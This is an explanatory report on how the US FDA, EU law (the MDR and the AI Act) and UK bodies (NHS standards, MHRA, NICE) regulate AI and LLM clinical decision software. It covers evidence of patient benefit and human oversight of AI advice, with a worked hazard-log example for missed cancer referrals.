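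### Updates and duties after launch

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. Getting one each time is slow for AI software that the company retrains often, so the FDA can agree to certain changes in advance. The company describes those changes in a predetermined change control plan, along with how it will test each new version and what results that version must achieve.

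A plan for a sepsis alarm might, for example, let the company retrain the model every year on recent patients. The company could release the new version if it caught at least 80% of cases in a fixed set of records with no more false alarms than before. Using the alarm for children would be outside the plan and need a new submission. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

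These plans suit changes that the device maker controls. Many LLM products run on another company's model, which that company may change on its own schedule. The FDA has raised the idea of letting model owners voluntarily describe their models in confidential files. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

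After launch, a device maker must run a quality system and report to the FDA certain malfunctions and any deaths or serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to. The quality rules require new checks when the design changes, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that a generative tool can get worse without any distinct change. Injury reports can also miss failures that nobody connects with the device, such as a sepsis alarm that fails to sound. Makers of exempt software don't have these duties under device law, so hospitals that use it must rely largely on their own monitoring.

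Of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Companies that skip validation may be less careful in other ways, so the lack of validation may not be what caused the recalls.

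### A withdrawn guidance and a discussion paper

On 7 January 2026, the day after it revised the exemption guidance, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. That guidance had adopted internationally agreed principles, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). Under these principles, an evaluation checks whether the software's output has a sound link to the medical condition, whether the software processes its data correctly, and whether the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. The newsletter post *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered* criticizes the agency for offering no replacement. Guidance is not binding, so the legal standard for devices stayed the same, but companies lost a general explanation of how software can meet it.

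On 18 August, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no rules. According to Lenz, it proposes judging risk by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be and how independently the software acts. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. An AI that renews prescriptions, as in Utah's pilot, would move from the third level to the fourth as physicians stop reviewing each renewal.

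The paper also suggests assessing generative AI somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, who pass exams and then practise under supervision. A product would first undergo benchmark tests. The FDA would then look for "clinical confirmation", which could come from past patients' data, actors playing patients, clinicians' ratings, a prospective study, or running the software silently alongside normal care. This would clearly improve on benchmarks alone, but most of these methods assess the software's answers, and only a prospective study could measure what happened to patients who received the advice.

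Covington criticises the paper for not specifying how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which generative tools are devices. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency was still planning its policy in early November. Formal guidance could take years, since the main guidance on AI devices came several years after the FDA's first discussion paper on them in 2019.

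### How many AI devices have patient-outcome trials

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
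| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcomes evaluated | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes included death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to function. The researchers classified each trial by its main outcome, so a trial that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome would not count as having a patient-centred outcome. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 had 500 or fewer participants. The researchers' breakdown lists four of the 34 as retrospective, so the count of prospective trials is slightly too high.

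The search could also have missed relevant studies. The researchers took trial numbers from the summaries that the FDA publishes with 510(k) clearances, and some summaries were not available in full. A trial that began after clearance would not normally appear in its device's summary. This step would also miss trials of De Novo or fully approved devices, which have different documents and need stronger evidence. A separate search of published papers relied on product names and words such as "mortality" and "readmission", so it could miss papers that used other terms. The researchers did not systematically look for unregistered studies, and companies may have unpublished studies.

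The Swedish mammography trial seems to be one of the trials missing from Abulibdeh and colleagues' count. The trial used Transpara, which the FDA has cleared, and their introduction cites an early report of it. But their count includes no trial conducted solely in one country other than the United States.

Three is therefore best read as a minimum, but even if the search had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be only 30, or 2.2% of devices. A bigger problem is that the low percentage is hard to interpret. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and nobody expects proof that software that measures the heart on a scan saves lives. The study also doesn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which often lack outcome trials too.

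### The dispute over proof of benefit

Critics argue that current standards do not establish that clinical AI helps patients. The best-known statement of this view is the JAMA Summit report *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of an October 2024 meeting. Medical Economics (2025) summarises it as a warning that evidence of real-world value is still relatively scarce. One reason is that much health AI falls outside conventional regulation, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, so stricter device rules alone would not solve the problem.

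*The illusion of safety* examined the FDA's public files on tools that are devices and found that many did not clearly demonstrate clinical benefit or show that the tool would work elsewhere. The agency may hold confidential data that fills some of these gaps, but a hospital choosing a product can't see it. Abulibdeh and colleagues contrast this with new drugs, which usually need large randomised trials before sale. They add that companies have little reason to pay for a trial, because investors reward clearance and insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not outcomes improve.

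Supporters of a lighter approach think evidence should match risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that requirements should rise gradually with risk, and that a framework that is too strict or too lenient could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, which would save money under lighter rules, but its concern about delay is serious. The stroke programme in China was followed by about ten fewer vascular events per 1,000 patients within three months. If regulators kept an equally effective tool from 100,000 patients while they waited for proof, about 1,000 would have an avoidable event.

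Without the trial, nobody would know that the programme had this effect. Another tool with equally good benchmark scores might do nothing, or do harm, and regulators would have had no reliable way to tell it apart from the programme.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and large outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Even 2,000 would often be too few, since reliably detecting a fall in the rate of a bad outcome from 2% to 1% takes about 4,600 patients.

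The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The American Hospital Association warned that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for this monitoring, according to 24x7, a trade magazine.

Monitoring can catch a tool that fails often, but it can't show a benefit without a comparison. One solution would be to introduce a promising tool first in some hospitals, chosen at random, and compare their patients with those elsewhere. Patients in the first hospitals would get the tool without waiting for the final results. This would be excessive for a tool that only reformats notes, but it seems a reasonable condition for one that decides who gets treatment or who is sent home.

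## Evidence required in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is a medical device, even if a doctor reads every output. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can review. But a doctor's involvement can put the software in a lower risk class, and in the United Kingdom it can count as a safeguard against the software's mistakes.

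### How the EU classes decision software

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Makers of class I software generally certify it themselves.

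A literal reading of Rule 11 would put a great deal of software in class III, because a wrong decision about almost any illness can kill someone in the worst case. National regulators read the rule less strictly in the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which is not legally binding. Their reading takes into account how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines the care.

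| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A tool that only informs a doctor about a possible heart attack can therefore be two risk classes below one that makes the diagnosis. As in the United States, the rules are based on the assumption that the doctor's judgement makes the software safer, but in Europe the maker still needs clinical evidence and an outside assessment.

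In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some software into lower classes. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), companies would benefit mainly because devices moved to a low enough class would no longer need a notified body. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match classes to clinical risk and avoid placing software with little effect on patients in high classes.

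### Clinical evaluation and follow-up

Every device needs a clinical evaluation. The maker first writes a plan that states the intended patients, the claimed benefits and how it will judge whether those benefits outweigh the risks. It then gathers published studies, data on equivalent devices and its own results, and assesses them in a report. Under EU guidance from 2020, software makers should provide the same three kinds of evidence as under the guidance the FDA withdrew in January. The maker of a tool that recommends antibiotics for urinary infections would have to show that the tool's inputs indicate an infection, that the tool processes them correctly and that its recommendations are useful for the intended patients.

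Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, meaning a study in people, though the MDR allows exceptions. Makers of lower-class devices can often rely on existing data. The MDR counts better diagnosis or patient management as a clinical benefit, so a company can meet the standard with process measures, without showing that patients recover more often.

After launch, the maker must keep collecting clinical data under a follow-up plan or justify not doing so. It must update its safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for classes IIb and III. It usually has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 days to report a death. It must also report any significant rise in less serious incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk. Follow-up studies can detect unreported problems, such as missed referrals, but only if the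 plan includes checks for them.

Some older software does not yet meet these standards. If a company certified its own software as class I under the previous law and Rule 11 now requires a notified body to assess it, the software can stay on the market until the end of 2028. The company must have applied to a notified body in time and must not significantly change the software's design or purpose.

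### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on high-risk AI. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. For decision software, this generally means class IIa or above. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the device maker, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, reduce the risks and judge whether those that remain are acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The article sets no minimum figure, so a sepsis alarm with 80% sensitivity could be acceptable in one setting and not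 in another.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

A hospital that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but people who know about automation bias can still be influenced by it. In the Pakistani experiment, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their AI training.

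### Dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law gives equal protection |
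| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, including emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI devices that need a notified body |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A triage chatbot could be high-risk both as a device and as a listed use. Such a product should follow the device assessment procedure, but the regulation is unclear about which of the two starting dates applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one.

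Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from recertifying products that have not changed. It could also discourage a company from replacing an old LLM with a safer one, if the replacement counts as a significant change.

The December 2025 proposal would also have taken medical devices out of most of the AI Act. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that copying the Act's safeguards into device law would make those safeguards depend on later rules of uncertain timing and scope. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to keep devices fully within the Act, according to Gleiss Lutz. But in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected the overlap between the two laws to come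 up again in the MDR revision.

That revision is not yet law, and the present Rule 11 applies until a final text takes effect. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council reached a political agreement on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026).

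The new classes could matter more than the delay. If a tool moves from class IIa to class I, it no longer needs outside assessment by a notified body. Unless its use is on the separate list, it is also exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, including the oversight requirements of Article 14.

### The NHS clinical safety standards

England has two further standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products, such as hospitals and general practices. Each must keep three things:

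- a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, why, how badly it could hurt patients and what reduces the risk
- a clinical safety case, which uses the log and other evidence to argue that the product is safe enough for its intended use
- a named clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable experience who oversees this work and approves the safety case

The two sets of documents should differ because the manufacturer and the practice know about different risks. For example, a manufacturer may know that its model misses some referrals, while only the practice knows that temporary doctors often use the tool without training.

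The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and there is no replacement yet. NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately cover AI. Focus group participants in the review wanted the standards to stay mandatory but considered enforcement too weak. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

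According to the review, health bodies still only have a duty to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as "legally required". Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers, and NHS England is likely to use these powers.

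NHS buyers check clinical safety through a supplier questionnaire, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. The version in use since April 2026 no longer requires the safety officer to have taken NHS Digital's own training, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026).

### A hazard entry for a missed referral

Suppose a group of general practices uses an LLM tool that reads the doctor's notes and suggests next steps. English guidelines advise an urgent referral for possible bladder cancer when someone aged 45 or over has visible blood in the urine that an infection does not explain. The practices see 200 such patients a year, 10 of whom have cancer. The tool fails to suggest the referral for 20 of the 200. These patient numbers are invented.

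| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with possible bladder cancer does not get an urgent referral |
| Cause | The LLM blames the blood on an infection and suggests only antibiotics |
| Possible harm | Doctors find the cancer months later, when it is harder to treat |
| Existing control | The doctor reads the advice and decides |
| Evidence that it works | In a test with 40 planted omissions, doctors noticed 20 |
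| Risk with this control | 10 missed referrals a year, or one delayed cancer diagnosis every two years |
| Added control | A fixed rule, separate from the LLM, prompts a referral when the notes of a patient aged 45 or over mention blood in the urine |
| Evidence that it works | In the records of 100 past patients who needed a referral, the rule found 80 |
| Remaining risk | 2 missed referrals a year, or one delayed diagnosis every ten years |

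Without the fifth row, the entry would show only that a doctor reviews the advice, and nobody could tell whether this existing control prevents most of the missed referrals or very few. The test gives only a rough estimate. If doctors notice 20 of 40 planted omissions, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 34% to 66%, which means between 7 and 13 missed referrals a year before the rule is added.

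The remaining risk of two missed referrals a year also depends on the rule working as well on the ten patients whom both the LLM and the doctor missed as on other patients. If nobody recorded the blood in the urine of four of those ten, the rule cannot catch them. It would catch about five of the other six, leaving five missed referrals a year. The practices could look for such cases by checking which patients later diagnosed with bladder cancer had seen a doctor about blood in their urine.

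Hazard logs usually rate risks from 1 to 5, based on severity and likelihood. In the example matrix in the NHS guidance, a hazard that could kill one patient scores 3 whether its likelihood is "medium" or "low". A control could therefore prevent most of the missed referrals without changing the score, so an estimate of how many are missed is also useful to record. The practices should also repeat the test of planted omissions when the supplier changes the model, because doctors may become less vigilant if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

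### The MHRA and NICE

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain's rules still derive from the EU law that preceded the MDR. Under these rules, much decision software falls in class I and needs no outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after launch and report serious incidents.

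The UK government said in 2022 that it would move much medical software into a higher risk class. In a call for evidence that ended in February 2026, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The 761 responses came from people who chose to take part, so the percentage does not measure opinion across the health service.

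The call for evidence was for a National Commission that the MHRA had set up to advise on new rules. The commission published its recommendations in September. MHRA's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* names Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, as one of the two professors who presented them. The commission proposes staged authorisation, in which a new tool would first be used, with extra controls, in health organisations that are ready for AI while its maker gathers evidence for full approval. According to HTN, the commission also wants more regular reports on how AI devices perform and a way for the MHRA to authorise some changes in advance, much as the FDA does.

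Staged authorisation could produce the missing evidence of benefit, provided the first stage includes a comparison group. None of this is policy yet, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the government will respond separately.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether technologies are worth using in the NHS. It does not license them. Its evidence standards framework, which it revised in 2022 to cover AI, has three tiers:

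| Tier | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Software that schedules staff | Mainly that it is well designed and provides the claimed savings or other benefits |
| B | Apps that give general health information or record symptoms | Also that the information is reliable and the product performs as claimed |
| C | Software that diagnoses, treats or guides an individual's care | Also studies of effectiveness, ideally against current NHS care |

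Most clinical decision support belongs in tier C of NICE's framework. The framework therefore comes closer than the device rules to requiring evidence that a tool improves on existing care, though the benefit need not be a patient outcome. NICE can also recommend a promising product for use while the NHS gathers more evidence, as it did in 2025 with four AI tools for detecting fractures on X-rays.

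### Standards for reporting studies

Regulators and NICE can judge a study only if its report describes what the researchers did. Three international guidelines list the details that reports on medical AI should include.

| Guideline | Studies it covers | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, usually small studies of AI decision support in live care | How clinicians used the tool, when they disagreed with it, errors and risks to patients |
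| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI | The software version, how it handled poor data, how its output affected decisions, any analysis of its errors |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies that develop, adapt or evaluate LLMs for health care | The exact model, the prompts, the data, how people or software judged the answers |

Many disputes about the studies discussed earlier concern such details. For example, a reader cannot interpret an under-triage rate without knowing whether the chatbot had to choose from lettered answers or could write freely.

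These guidelines govern how studies are reported. Good reporting makes weak evidence easier to recognise, but meeting the guidelines does not certify that a system is safe. A trial report could meet every item of CONSORT-AI even if the trial found that the AI doubled the death rate. The guidelines also set no minimum accuracy or sample size.

### What each system asks of the human in the loop

The AI Act regulates oversight mainly through design and staffing. The provider must design the AI so that people can understand and override it, and the hospital must appoint someone who can do both. A review screen like g-AMIE's would meet much of Article 14 even if the physician's edits did not improve the advice. The NHS standards treat the clinician as one control among several, so the safety case has to explain how much risk the clinician removes. The clinical safety officer is responsible for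 that analysis but usually does not review the AI's advice to individual patients.

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom explicitly requires anyone to measure how often the reviewer catches the AI's errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no detection rate. It generally requires two people to separately verify a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but it has no such rule for medical advice. Hospitals must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the European Union's 2026 amendment they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

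EU and UK rules both give grounds for asking how well clinicians catch an AI's errors. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, a company must judge the remaining risk acceptable, which is hard to do if that judgement relies on a reviewer whose performance nobody has tested. Under the NHS standards, organisations are expected to check that their controls work, but the standards don't specify how. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers are asked to report how often clinicians agree with the AI, but this doesn't show whether clinicians catch its errors, because a doctor who accepted every recommendation would agree 100% of the time.

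The technical standards for the AI Act and the new versions of the NHS standards are still to come, so either could add a test of whether users catch the AI's errors. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's health safety investigator, welcomes the commission's attention to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other. A useful requirement would be to plant realistic errors, including omissions, in the advice typical users see at their normal workload, and to publish the share they catch alongside the AI's accuracy.
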